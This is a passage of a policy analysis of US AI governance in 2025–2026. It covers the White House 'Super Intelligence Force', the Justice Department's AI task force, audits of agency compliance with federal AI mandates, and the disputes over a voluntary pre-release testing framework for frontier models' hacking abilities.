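The White House has released few details of the charter, so most public information about it comes from press accounts, which Hindustan Times summarises. The charter reportedly names three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, head of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Treasury Secretary Scott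 Bessent. David Sacks, the previous AI czar, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government.

This makes Michael a vice chair of a group in which his own boss, Hegseth, is an ordinary member. Clayton might chair a meeting that the vice president attends. He cannot give either man orders, so a serious disagreement would have to go to Wiles or Trump.

The vice chairs bring useful powers. Kupor's agency can make it easier to hire specialists, Ferguson's commission can sue companies, and Michael works for the government's biggest buyer of AI. These accounts do not mention Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department houses CAISI. No full list of members seems to be public, so he may well be a member. If he is not, the Force will have to get its technical advice about frontier models another way, such as through CAISI's informal reports to the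 White House.

The Force's legal basis is also unclear. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* traces it to Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on 29 September. But STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) describes that order as a terminology order, requiring agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Trump announced the Force itself on Truth Social.

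The Force has 120 days to report to the president, so its report is due around 1 February 2027 if that period began with the announcement. Its subjects include biosecurity and AI risks to finance, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and the water supply. The report should also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of too much regulation.

According to Hindustan Times, the charter proposes examining whether AI laboratories should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards. STL.News, relaying Reuters, describes a more modest task of examining existing ways to report incidents and improving the response under existing powers. Both accounts may be accurate, since the Force could use existing powers where they apply and recommend a new law for the rest,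 including the legal duty, which it could not create by itself.

The companies' target date for reviewing their compliance with the September accord is one day before the Force's report is due, so the Force will have to write about this attempt at self-regulation knowing little about how well it works.

### The dispute over its authority

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, welcomed Clayton's appointment because he thought AI needed serious attention "at the highest levels of government". But MeriTalk reports that he said nobody yet knew what authority the role carried, or whether it included developing safety standards or reviewing the most advanced models. He also accused the administration of resisting safeguards without offering a serious alternative.

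House Democrats Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer were less welcoming. Trahan said the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce concrete protections or be a public relations exercise.

As Trahan notes, the next president could dissolve the Force without anyone's approval. But executive action can sometimes outlast the president who took it, as Trump's 2020 order on government AI did at the Treasury. The Force might also last if its report leads to orders that agencies build into their work.

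Trump's case for the Force starts from the view that new restrictions could slow an industry the United States leads. In September he promised to look for "BAD" uses of the technology and said the government could find them "with our already existing Criminal and Civil Justice System". CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) reports that he also expects the companies to police themselves. If he is right, the agencies already have most of the powers they need, and it makes sense to give them a coordinator rather than a new law.

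Courts usually act after the harm is done, and a judge cannot recall a model that a million people have downloaded. Prosecutors must also show that someone broke a law, and selling a model that is dangerously good at hacking may be legal.

Clayton makes the competitive argument that "the risk of not being first is high." He expects ways of governing AI to develop through dialogue, and points to how the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which he chaired from 2017 to 2020, manage risk. But both agencies have legal powers that the Force lacks. Under Clayton, the SEC brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions and obtained over $10 billion in penalties and surrendered profits, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* Federal Reserve examiners can demand to see a bank's records.

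Banks and brokers are probably more forthcoming with these regulators because refusing can be expensive, which is another example of Scharpf's shadow of hierarchy. The Force cannot make such a threat itself, so it has to rely on its members, chiefly Ferguson's commission, or on the Justice Department to make it.

### The Justice Department's task force

On 13 October, nine days after Trump announced the Force, Attorney General Todd Blanche signed a memorandum creating the Super Intelligence Task Force inside the Justice Department. The department made it public on 5 November. The task force includes representatives from the FBI, the Solicitor General's office and the divisions that handle antitrust, civil, criminal, fraud and national security cases.

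National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* quotes the memorandum's list of the task force's functions. The task force organises criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, keeps the department's investigations from interfering with one another, and recommends priorities. It also serves as the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force, writes guidance for prosecutors, and advises on legislation.

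The new task force absorbed one that the previous attorney general, Pam Bondi, had created in January to challenge state AI laws in court. Her memorandum establishing it, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Department of Justice, 2026), quotes a complaint that state regulation creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". The combined task force is therefore responsible for prosecuting the misuse of AI and for opposing some state AI laws.

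Blanche has an advantage over Clayton because the FBI and the US attorneys' offices are part of his department. If they disagree about who should investigate a company, he can decide. The memorandum relies on a milder measure, notification. If the task force asks, prosecutors should tell it when they open an AI investigation and again before they file charges or settle.

National Law Review finds no express requirement for approval, but expects the notices to slow investigations and give companies' lawyers another place to argue their case. ExecutiveGov reports that, according to the memorandum, the process should not slow cases down, and that prosecutors can skip it in an emergency. Prosecutors do not formally need approval from headquarters, but one who gets a sceptical question from there will probably wait until she has answered it.

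On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors will evaluate compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. Prosecutors consider these programmes when they decide whether to charge a company and what settlement to accept. Stephen Weiss, a co-chair of the task force, urged companies to limit the authority of their AI agents, monitor effects in real time and "welcome independent testing". Companies that fear prosecution therefore have a reason to accept testing that no statute requires.

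The task force increases coordination within the Justice Department. Two US attorneys investigating the same company are more likely to learn of each other's work, and the Super Intelligence Force has a single office to contact.

The Justice Department's guidance may add a division between departments. It describes what a responsible AI company does, while the Force is working on standards for advanced models and the auditors under the September accord will need their own. An auditor could approve controls that a prosecutor later finds inadequate. Blanche's statement on the guidance mentions unnamed "interagency partners", who may already have dealt with this problem.

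The guidance also came out two months before the Force's own report was due. Either the Force was content with this, or it could not make the department wait. The Force could still avoid conflicting standards by adopting the department's guidance in February, which would be much easier than changing it after companies have spent a year complying.

### Does having a body mean that it works?

International comparisons often look at whether a country has the right institutions. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assesses 24 countries on six dimensions, using 22 indicators and public information up to 31 August 2026. It finds that most of the countries are relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker at technical evaluation, verifying compliance and accountability.

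Fewer than 30 percent of the countries, or seven at most, have fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. The same is true of the capacity to control how AI systems are deployed. The report warns against treating its results as a ranking. Its contributors include people from AI companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, and its data stop five weeks before Trump announced the Force.

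The earlier AGILE Index of 2025 scores 40 countries on 43 indicators. It sensibly separates a country's instruments for governing AI from their effectiveness. But Zeng is a leading author of both schemes, so agreement between them would not be independent confirmation.

A government can create a council quickly, but a system for reporting incidents needs staff, secure channels and companies willing to use it. Governments also tend to create coordinating bodies when coordination is going badly, and agencies that already work well together may never need one.

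The existence of an AI council is weak evidence that a government coordinates well, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose half of all governments coordinate well, and 90 percent of those have a council, compared with 75 percent of the rest. Finding a council then raises the probability of good coordination only from 50 to about 55 percent (0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.75)). If 60 percent of the good coordinators have an incident system that companies actually use, compared with 10 percent of the rest, finding such a system raises the probability from 50 to about 86 percent.

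A group must do more than exist to meet GAO's leading practices for collaboration. The 2023 guide lists eight: defining common outcomes, ensuring accountability, bridging organisational cultures, identifying and sustaining leadership, clarifying roles, including the relevant participants, pooling resources and information, and putting agreements in writing.

By these standards, the Super Intelligence Force is strong on leadership because it has a named chair with access to the president, although Clayton also oversees the intelligence agencies. Its deadline provides some accountability. It is weaker on roles, as Warner complained, and press accounts mention no budget. A written charter seems to exist, but agencies that have not seen it cannot use it to settle disputes. The Force may also struggle to bridge agency cultures, because intelligence officers learn to keep secrets and consumer-protection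 lawyers bring their cases in public.

The Justice Department's task force does better on roles and written guidance because its memorandum sets out its functions and when prosecutors should notify it, though this is easier to arrange within one department.

Trump's goal for the Force, that America "continues to lead the World", is too vague to show how much the Force contributed. Incident reporting would be a fairer test. By the end of 2027, an AI company that discovers a break-in should know which office to call, and the agencies that protect banks and water systems should hear about it the same day.

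## How far agencies comply with central AI requirements

The Super Intelligence Force can recommend incident reporting and the president can order it, but agency staff still have to handle the reports from companies. Since 2022, researchers and auditors have repeatedly checked whether American agencies do what central AI policy requires. Their results look contradictory, partly because "compliance" can mean three things.

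An agency may produce a document that an order requires, such as a plan or an inventory. It may change a practice, for example by having staff check a system's output before acting on it. Or it may reduce a risk, so that fewer people come to harm.

Suppose the benefits office's software wrongly flags 1,000 honest claimants a year, and caseworkers catch 300 of the errors. The office writes the impact assessment that M-25-21 requires, and 700 people still lose their payments. It then tells caseworkers to review every flag. If they are rushed and mostly agree with the software, the figure stays near 700. In a year when the office filed nothing, the figure might also fall to 200 because the vendor released a better model.

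Documents still have some value. The Federation of American Scientists argues that risk assessments, inventories and ways to contest a decision affect whether people come to trust government AI, for example in Medicare. Inventories also help auditors, who can't check a system that nobody has listed. But most of the American evidence concerns documents, because outsiders can count them. Much less of it covers practices, and almost none covers risks.

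### Under 40 percent, then 13 out of 13

The earliest systematic check covered three mandates: a 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI, a 2020 executive order on trustworthy AI in government, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) divided the mandates into 45 requirements and searched public sources in October and November 2022 for evidence that each had been met. They could verify fewer than 40 percent.

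The 2019 order led to a requirement that agencies publish plans for regulating AI, but about 88 percent of the 41 agencies probably covered had not done so. The 2020 order required agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses. Roughly half had not, including some that demonstrably used machine learning.

*Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), is an earlier report by the same three researchers on the same search, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence. A search of public sources also misses anything agencies did privately. Still, the law required these inventories to be public, so an agency that prepared one but did not publish it had not fully complied.

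GAO, which could question the agencies directly, reported in December 2023 on 23 of the 24 large agencies. It left out Defense because it had recently reviewed that department's AI. Twenty agencies listed about 1,200 current and planned uses, and three said they had none. Only five of the 20 inventories gave complete information on every use. The other 15 had missing or wrong data, and two included software that the agencies later decided was not AI. Ten agencies had met all the requirements specific to them, 12 had met some, and one was exempt.

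Nine months later, GAO found that the government had fully implemented all 13 requirements it examined from Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI.

However, the order contained more than 100 requirements. GAO chose ones that were due by the end of March 2024, affected AI management or hiring across the government, and had clear deliverables. GAO had sensible reasons for choosing this sample, but it was a favourable one, because officials are more likely to complete a task if they can tell when they have finished it.

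The responsible bodies also had an easier job than most. They were White House offices, including OMB, and two agencies that serve the rest of the government, the General Services Administration and the Office of Personnel Management. Their tasks included convening a council, setting up a task force and issuing guidance to others. Two of the 13 requirements were only to "consider" something.

GAO also rated requirements as fully met when the work was late. For example, the General Services Administration was supposed to issue a framework for prioritizing new technologies in its security reviews of cloud services by January 2024, but it issued the final version on 27 June.

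Measured compliance can depend heavily on which requirements an auditor checks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an order has 100 requirements. Central offices complete 95 percent of the 30 simple tasks assigned to them, and ordinary agencies complete 40 percent of the other 70. The government then completes about 57 percent of the order, but an auditor who checks only 13 of the simple tasks has about an even chance of finding all of them done (0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51).

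Lawrence and her colleagues counted every requirement in the three mandates they studied, while GAO picked a few that central bodies could complete by themselves. GAO's result shows that central bodies can issue instructions more or less on schedule, but it does not measure how many agencies followed them.

### Officers, plans and budgets

In *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025), Wang, Suzgun and colleagues at Stanford, working with ACUS, studied how far agencies complied with government-wide duties under Executive Order 14110 and OMB's memorandum M-24-10, the Biden-era predecessor of M-25-21. They searched the public records of 266 agencies as of 20 October 2024 and interviewed some Chief AI Officers anonymously.

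Of the 35 largest agencies, 30 (86 percent) had published either a compliance plan or a statement that they did not use AI. The rate for the plans required under the 2019 order was 12 percent. The comparison slightly favors the later mandate, because the 12 percent comes from a different group of about 40 agencies and the 35 largest have more staff than most, but the gap is far too wide for this to explain all of it. Nineteen of the 24 large departments and agencies met the September 2024 deadline, and the other five published within weeks.

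Large agencies were much more likely than smaller ones to have publicly named a Chief AI Officer. Of the 266 agencies, 80 had done so, including 33 of the 35 largest but only 47 of the 231 smaller ones, or about 20 percent. Some of the others may have appointed an officer without announcing it.

Wang and colleagues found that 89 percent of these officers already had another major job, most often as chief information officer, and that only one agency had recruited from outside government. An agency can satisfy the requirement by giving an existing official an additional title. This may work well if the official has time and knows the subject. A little over half of the officers had some experience in technology outside government, though less often in AI.

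The plans give a rough idea of how detailed the agencies' commitments were. Of the 42 agencies that filed one, 37 mentioned an internal body to govern AI and 25 reported developing guidance on generative AI. Fourteen said they were setting up safeguards and oversight for generative AI, and only nine explained how the safeguards worked. An agency could have had good safeguards and described them badly, but neither OMB nor the public can use a plan to check safeguards it leaves out.

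About two-thirds of agencies did not specifically ask Congress for AI money in their 2025 budgets. Most of those that did asked for fairly little, on average about $270,000 for the Chief AI Officer's office, which might pay for one or two senior employees. The Defense Department, however, asked for $435 million for its Chief Digital and AI Office. The president's 2025 budget went to Congress in March 2024, the same month OMB issued M-24-10, so agencies had settled most of their figures before they saw what the memorandum required. The missing and small requests are therefore weaker evidence of indifference than they would otherwise be.

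When M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, every agency had to submit a new compliance plan to OMB, a year after the first one. Agencies that had ignored the first requirement had avoided preparing a plan that was soon replaced, and officials who expect policy to change with the president have a reason to delay complying.

### Agencies that agree and do nothing

Auditors check whether agencies have acted on past recommendations. GAO's 2023 review of inventories made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. Agencies had implemented only four of them by July 2025, according to the September 2025 GAO survey that counted 94 current requirements.

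Agencies made less progress than even those four implemented recommendations suggest. The Office of Personnel Management carried out two by listing the programmes that let federal employees work temporarily in another agency and recommending how to use them to spread AI skills. The Department of Transportation carried out one by sending OMB its plans. OMB had disagreed with the fourth, but GAO counted it as implemented because Executive Order 14110 already contained the schedule of guidance that GAO wanted. President Trump revoked that order six months after GAO closed the recommendation.

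Commerce told GAO that it planned to correct its inventory by the end of September 2024, Agriculture by 1 December and Energy by 31 December. None of the three had implemented GAO's recommendations by July 2025. The Department of Homeland Security submitted a newer inventory, but GAO found it still had gaps. Some of the delay may be in the record-keeping, since GAO closes a recommendation only after seeing the evidence, and OMB had changed its inventory instructions in the meantime.

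The ten existing oversight groups mostly advise and coordinate, and none of them can correct the Department of Agriculture's AI inventory, so adding more groups would not obviously have helped.

A later GAO audit, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), examines 13 AI purchases at four agencies: Defense, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration. The auditors read 44 contracts and agreements from 2018 to early 2025 and interviewed the officials responsible. OMB wanted agencies to share what they learned from buying AI, such as which contract terms protect their data, through an online repository that the General Services Administration would build.

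OMB had told agencies to share their lessons from buying software, but officials at all four agencies said they were not prepared to do so because their agencies' policies did not require them to collect such lessons. The four included the General Services Administration, which owns the repository for these lessons.

All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to change their policies, but their record of agreeing with GAO in 2023 is a reason for some caution about when they will do so. The 13 purchases in the audit are not a representative sample. All the contracts also predate OMB's April 2025 memorandum on buying AI, so the audit does not show whether newer contracts follow it.

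### The first year of M-25-21

Agencies' plans under M-25-21 were due in September 2025, and a more demanding requirement, to document the minimum practices for high-impact systems, followed on 3 April 2026. The Biden memorandum had set a deadline of 1 December 2024 for similar practices, and OMB had granted extensions for many systems. Because M-25-21 set a new deadline, a system that lacked safeguards in December 2024 could lawfully operate without some of them for another 16 months.

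Outsiders cannot easily judge how well agencies met the April deadline, because the public sees mainly the inventories and the summaries of waivers. Suppose one agency lists 100 high-impact systems and waives a safeguard for ten of them, while another lists five and waives none. The second appears to comply fully, but it may have another 95 systems that it decided were not high-impact.

An inspector general can find gaps that a published compliance plan does not show. Veterans Affairs, like every other cabinet department, published a compliance plan in 2024. In January 2026 its inspector general warned that the department's health service had no formal mechanism for identifying and tracking risks to patients from the generative AI chat tools its clinicians were using. The service was not necessarily in breach of M-25-21, because the April deadline was still three months away.

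### A cheap order and some costly ones

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The text, published in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents. It does not change existing regulations, contracts or grants, and it defines super intelligence using federal law's existing definition of artificial intelligence. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to propose a new legal definition.

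Kratsios used the term "super intelligence" before Trump ordered agencies to adopt it. Trump had argued for the term at the United Nations on 22 September, and Kratsios used it there the next day, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. This is an example of Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions, although one would expect a president's own adviser to adopt his vocabulary quickly.

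Others followed within weeks. On 23 October the Marine Corps told its personnel to use the new term in official writing. On 13 November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office and gave it a new logo and web address (The Vanguard USA, *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*). The Navy has since requested "Super Intelligence" concepts for arranging the systems inside a submarine.

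The rebranding did not change how anyone builds or tests AI. The Marine Corps kept its existing rules on security, privacy and responsible use, and the Pentagon office's programmes, contracts and partnerships continued as before. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* adds that the office expected to spend some weeks updating its digital systems.

Besides adopting the terminology the president ordered, the office made one other change, which the order had not required. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's redesigned website lists only two leaders and no longer names the people below them. This made it harder to find out who was responsible for Maven, the military's main AI system for command and intelligence, and Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running it.

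Agencies did not fully comply even with a change of terminology. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that officials were "mostly compliant" but their websites were inconsistent. A State Department page on AI supply chains opens with the new term but then uses "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced 12 awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the projects had "AI" in their names. Renaming one of them, AXIS ("AI-extended Interfacial Separations"), would also require a new acronym.

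Agencies have complied less well with orders that cost more to carry out. On 11 December 2025 the president signed Executive Order 14365 against what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" of state AI laws. The order gave Attorney General Pam Bondi 30 days to create a task force to challenge such laws in court, and she met the deadline in January.

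The same order gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish a review identifying the most burdensome state laws. It gave the Federal Trade Commission the same deadline to issue a policy statement on how the commission's statute applies to AI. Work due that March reportedly ran late.

Creating a task force requires a memorandum and lawyers already on the department's staff. Reviewing state laws takes more work, because Commerce must read many statutes and defend its choices against governors of both parties, whose states may lose federal broadband money if their laws are on the list.

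The White House science office also missed two deadlines in an order on biological research. AI safety researchers follow this subject closely because a person who used an AI model to design a dangerous virus would still have to get the DNA made and grow the virus in a laboratory. Executive Order 14292 of 5 May 2025 gave the office's director 90 days (until 3 August) to revise the rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA, and 120 days (until 2 September) to replace the policy on dangerous research with pathogens.

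| Task | Who had to do it | Time allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "Super Intelligence" | Every agency | No date set | Mostly done within weeks |
| Create a task force against state AI laws | Attorney general | 30 days | On time |
| Identify burdensome state AI laws | Commerce Department | 90 days | Reportedly late |
| Revise DNA screening rules | White House science office | 90 days | Late |
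| Replace the policy on dangerous pathogen research | White House science office | 120 days | Late |

These five tasks were chosen because their results are known, so they illustrate a pattern but don't prove it. They also differ in ways other than cost. For example, the terminology order had the president's personal attention, and pathogen research requires scientific judgements on which experts disagree. The two tasks from the December order make the fairest comparison, since the same president assigned them on the same day for the same purpose.

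### Why agencies fall short

Unwillingness does not explain the late tasks well. The science office is part of the White House, and the president can dismiss the commerce secretary, so neither had much to gain by resisting orders that the president plainly wanted carried out. Of the 19 agencies that GAO criticised in 2023, ten agreed with its recommendations to them, and only a few disagreed with any part.

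But an agency can sincerely agree with an auditor and still put its AI inventory behind all its other work that year. It is hard to tell from outside whether an agency gives AI safeguards a low priority or lacks the staff for them.

Many agencies lack the staff they need. In Axios' *AI executive order looms over underfunded agencies* (2024), Divyansh Kaushik, then of the Federation of American Scientists, said that the White House and Congress had neglected NIST for years and that this was hurting its work on Biden's order. Agencies had permission to hire more AI experts but struggled to attract engineers from Silicon Valley. In the 2024 compliance plans, 28 of 42 agencies reported barriers to using AI responsibly, most often a shortage of resources, expertise or technical infrastructure.

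Agencies have a reason to tell their budget office that they need more money, so these complaints should carry less weight. The gap between large and small agencies also suggests that money matters, but it may have other causes. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* describes wide variation in how much agencies use AI, and an agency that hardly uses it has little reason to appoint an officer for it. Money also cannot explain why publication of plans rose from 12 to 86 percent, because most agencies had not asked for any.

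Clearer instructions explain that rise better. Under the 2019 order, the White House science office never told agencies which of them had to write plans, and it rejected GAO's recommendation that it do so. In 2023 OMB still had not issued guidance required by the AI in Government Act, so agencies could not write the plans that were supposed to follow it. Lawrence and colleagues urged the centre to specify which agencies and which kinds of AI a mandate covered. M-24-10 listed agencies' duties and set a deadline for each, and most large agencies met the deadline for plans or came close.

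However, ChatGPT was released between the two mandates and got department heads talking about AI, so the instructions may explain only part of the improvement. Instructions also don't guarantee compliance. Executive Order 14292 assigned a named official a specific task with a deadline, which he missed.

By this reasoning, the AI Action Plan of July 2025 should have had uneven results. Stanford HAI's *Inside Trump's Ambitious AI Action Plan* notes that many of the plan's provisions lack timelines, a responsible agency or funding. If an official does not act on such a provision, it is unclear whether they have failed to comply.

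The remaining explanation is that agencies face no penalty for failing to comply. M-25-21 sets none, and GAO can only make recommendations. But agencies mostly obeyed the terminology order, which also sets no penalty, although Trump called people who still say "artificial intelligence" the enemy, and a career official might reasonably take that as a warning.

The earlier model of informal pressure, in which an agency weighs the burden of yielding against the likely sanction and the value of goodwill, helps explain why agencies comply with some requirements more than others. Changing a word takes very little effort, and anyone with a search engine can catch an agency that hasn't done it. A proper appeal process for benefits claimants requires staff and money every year, and its absence is visible mainly to claimants, who may not know that software was involved. A president with the same power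 to dismiss people in both cases will therefore get much more compliance on wording than on appeals.

The centre could therefore pay for the costly safeguards, since clear instructions alone do not give agencies the caseworkers they need. It could also make failures easier to detect, which would cost less than OMB might fear. If one in ten high-impact systems lacked a working appeal process, an auditor who examined 30 at random would have only about a 4 percent chance of finding no failures (0.9³⁰). The auditor would have to file a test appeal for each system, because an agency's documents will describe an appeal process even if nobody answers the appeals.

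## Divided authority over frontier model testing in the United States

Frontier models belong to companies, and no American statute makes an official responsible for deciding whether one is safe enough to release. The company that built the model decides. Parts of the government can still interfere, and during 2026 the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and the White House each did so in a different way.

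### Who holds which function

Asia Society divides the work of governing frontier models into five functions and finds that no American agency performs all five. The table is based on its account.

| Function | Who has a part in it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Technical evaluation | CAISI; for nuclear risks, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency and laboratories | Needs the companies' consent |
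| National security review | NSA, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, Office of the National Cyber Director, intelligence agencies | Less experience of testing AI models |
| Industrial policy | Commerce Department, through standards and export controls; White House science office | The science office has mostly promoted AI |
| Diplomacy | State Department; Treasury, whose secretary leads trade talks with China | The Treasury's team is small |
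| Political authorisation | The president and the officials he listens to | No settled process for decisions on release |

Commerce holds more of these functions than the table shows, because CAISI is part of it. The Commerce secretary oversees the staff who test models, the staff who write technical standards and the office that can ban exports. That makes Commerce the department best placed to combine knowledge of a model with power over it.

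The Energy Department does the most specialised testing. A model's answer about weapon design is hard to grade outside the government because the correct answer is often classified, so the company's engineers cannot lawfully look it up. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the American nuclear arsenal, therefore works with the national laboratories to test Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting. According to Asia Society, the NNSA and the laboratories were the only parts of the US government that had run classified tests on frontier models on an ongoing basis.

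NNSA and Anthropic have also built classifiers, programs that flag a conversation if it looks like work on a weapon rather than, for example, a student's question about reactors. Other developers can learn the method through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

NNSA has skilled staff, access to classified information and a company willing to have its models tested, but it has no authority over whether a model is released. It would also learn nothing about a model whose developer had never agreed to such tests.

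### The fight over who would test

In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maker, in major operating systems and web browsers. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that spring on a possible order to vet models before release. An early, unsigned draft would have made the vetting mandatory.

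By May, officials were fighting over who would test frontier models. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, describes a dispute between Commerce officials and national security aides that one person called a "knife fight". The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes a third group, officials sympathetic to the industry, who opposed much of what the other two wanted.

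Commerce had a good claim to authority over testing because CAISI already had testing agreements with five leading developers and worked with their staff regularly, which no security agency did. The NSA's claim rested on its skill at breaking into networks and its knowledge of how foreign governments do it. The NSA also already had access to Mythos. Defense One (2026) reports that Jim Himes, a Democratic congressman, said it would be "insane" not to give the agency the most capable hacking tools.

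Each agency also had a conflict of interest. Commerce promotes the industry whose products CAISI tests. The NSA both defends networks and attacks them, so if a model finds a flaw in widely used software, the agency may want to exploit it before anyone tells the maker. Himes's argument is persuasive on whether the NSA should have access, but it leaves open whether the NSA should be in charge.

Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already on their way to Washington. David Sacks, who was no longer the president's AI czar, had telephoned Trump that morning without the officials working on the order knowing. He reportedly warned that a voluntary review could become a licensing regime and help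 China catch up.

SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026) relays a Politico report that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also opposed the order and that OpenAI supported it. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the text and thought it "could have been a blocker", according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026).

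Trump signed a revised version of the order twelve days later. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* identifies two main changes. The government's access to a model before release fell from 90 days to 30, and the commerce secretary would take part only "through" the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body. Frazier and Rozenshtein quote a ban on licensing from the leaked May draft, though Defense One presents the same ban as new.

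The cut to 30 days need not reduce the total staff time available to test each model. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who pointed to a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. At that rate, testers would have about six models under review at any time if each review took 90 days, and about two if each took 30. A staff of 60 could assign ten people to each model for 90 days or 30 people to each for 30 days, which is 900 days of work per model in either case.

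The shorter window leaves less time for work that extra government testers cannot speed up. A hospital that learns of a flaw, for example, may need weeks to test a repair before installing it. The May draft would have given the hospital two more months.

### Section 3, step by step

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 begins by directing the departments of the Treasury, Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War) and Homeland Security to design a test of AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary process for using it. They had 60 days, until 1 August. Defense must act through the director of the NSA, and Homeland Security through the head of its cybersecurity agency.

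The order has the Treasury help design a hacking test, an odd role for a finance ministry, and puts it in charge of the clearinghouse for software flaws. Frazier and Rozenshtein suspect that this reflects Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's influence on AI policy after Mythos appeared.

The three departments must consult the president's chief of staff (through the national cyber director), his science adviser and the commerce secretary (through the director of NIST), but they can proceed over these officials' objections. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) notes that the order never mentions CAISI. Asia Society says security agencies lead the process in coordination with CAISI. That may be how it works in practice, but under the order CAISI has a role only if NIST's director brings it in. The Energy Department also has no role unless the three departments include it among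 "other agencies, as appropriate".

Next, the departments set a classified threshold, and the director of the NSA alone decides whether a particular model crosses it and becomes a "covered frontier model". The director must consult the national cyber director, the science adviser, the head of the cybersecurity agency and, as appropriate, other Defense officials. The commerce secretary and the head of NIST are not on this second list, so although NIST can help design the test, the order gives it no right to comment on the result.

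Developers may then ask whether a model they are building counts as covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get it early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, although some journalists have reported that they come before the public release. A company that wants its partners to have a model for a month before the public launch would need to give it to the government about two months before that launch.

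Mondaq notes that the order gives no criteria for choosing the partners. A bank that gets a powerful model early can fix its software before criminals have the same tool, while a rival bank has to wait. Hickok objects to giving an intelligence agency a role in that choice.

The order states that nothing "in this section" authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The NSA director decides whether a model is covered, but the order does not require anyone to decide whether it is safe to release. If the tests go badly, officials can ask the company to wait, but the company can lawfully release the model anyway.

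### A framework nobody outside can read

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials met the 1 August deadline but would not disclose what the document contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the tests cover models' hacking abilities. Semafor reports that the White House had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, and cites a Politico report that it would apply only to the most capable American models.

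In August, the non-profit Protect Democracy asked for the text of the White House framework for testing AI models. In early September, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies over the text, and criticism from Protect Democracy. The text was still secret a week later, on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the public still did not know, among other things, which models the framework covered.

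The government has good reasons to keep its test questions secret, but fewer to keep the testing procedure secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, compares the framework with export controls on encryption. For decades the government published the key lengths that triggered a review but classified its assessment methods, so a company could work out its obligations without learning which encryption the government could break. De Mooy wants the same approach for AI, along with a written reason for each decision, a way to appeal, and a rule that a company may release its model if the review misses its deadline.

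The last of these addresses a gap in Executive Order 14409, which allows "up to 30 days" but does not define when the period starts or what happens when it ends. If officials discover a problem on day 29, they need either the company's agreement to an extension or some other legal power.

### The department that could say no

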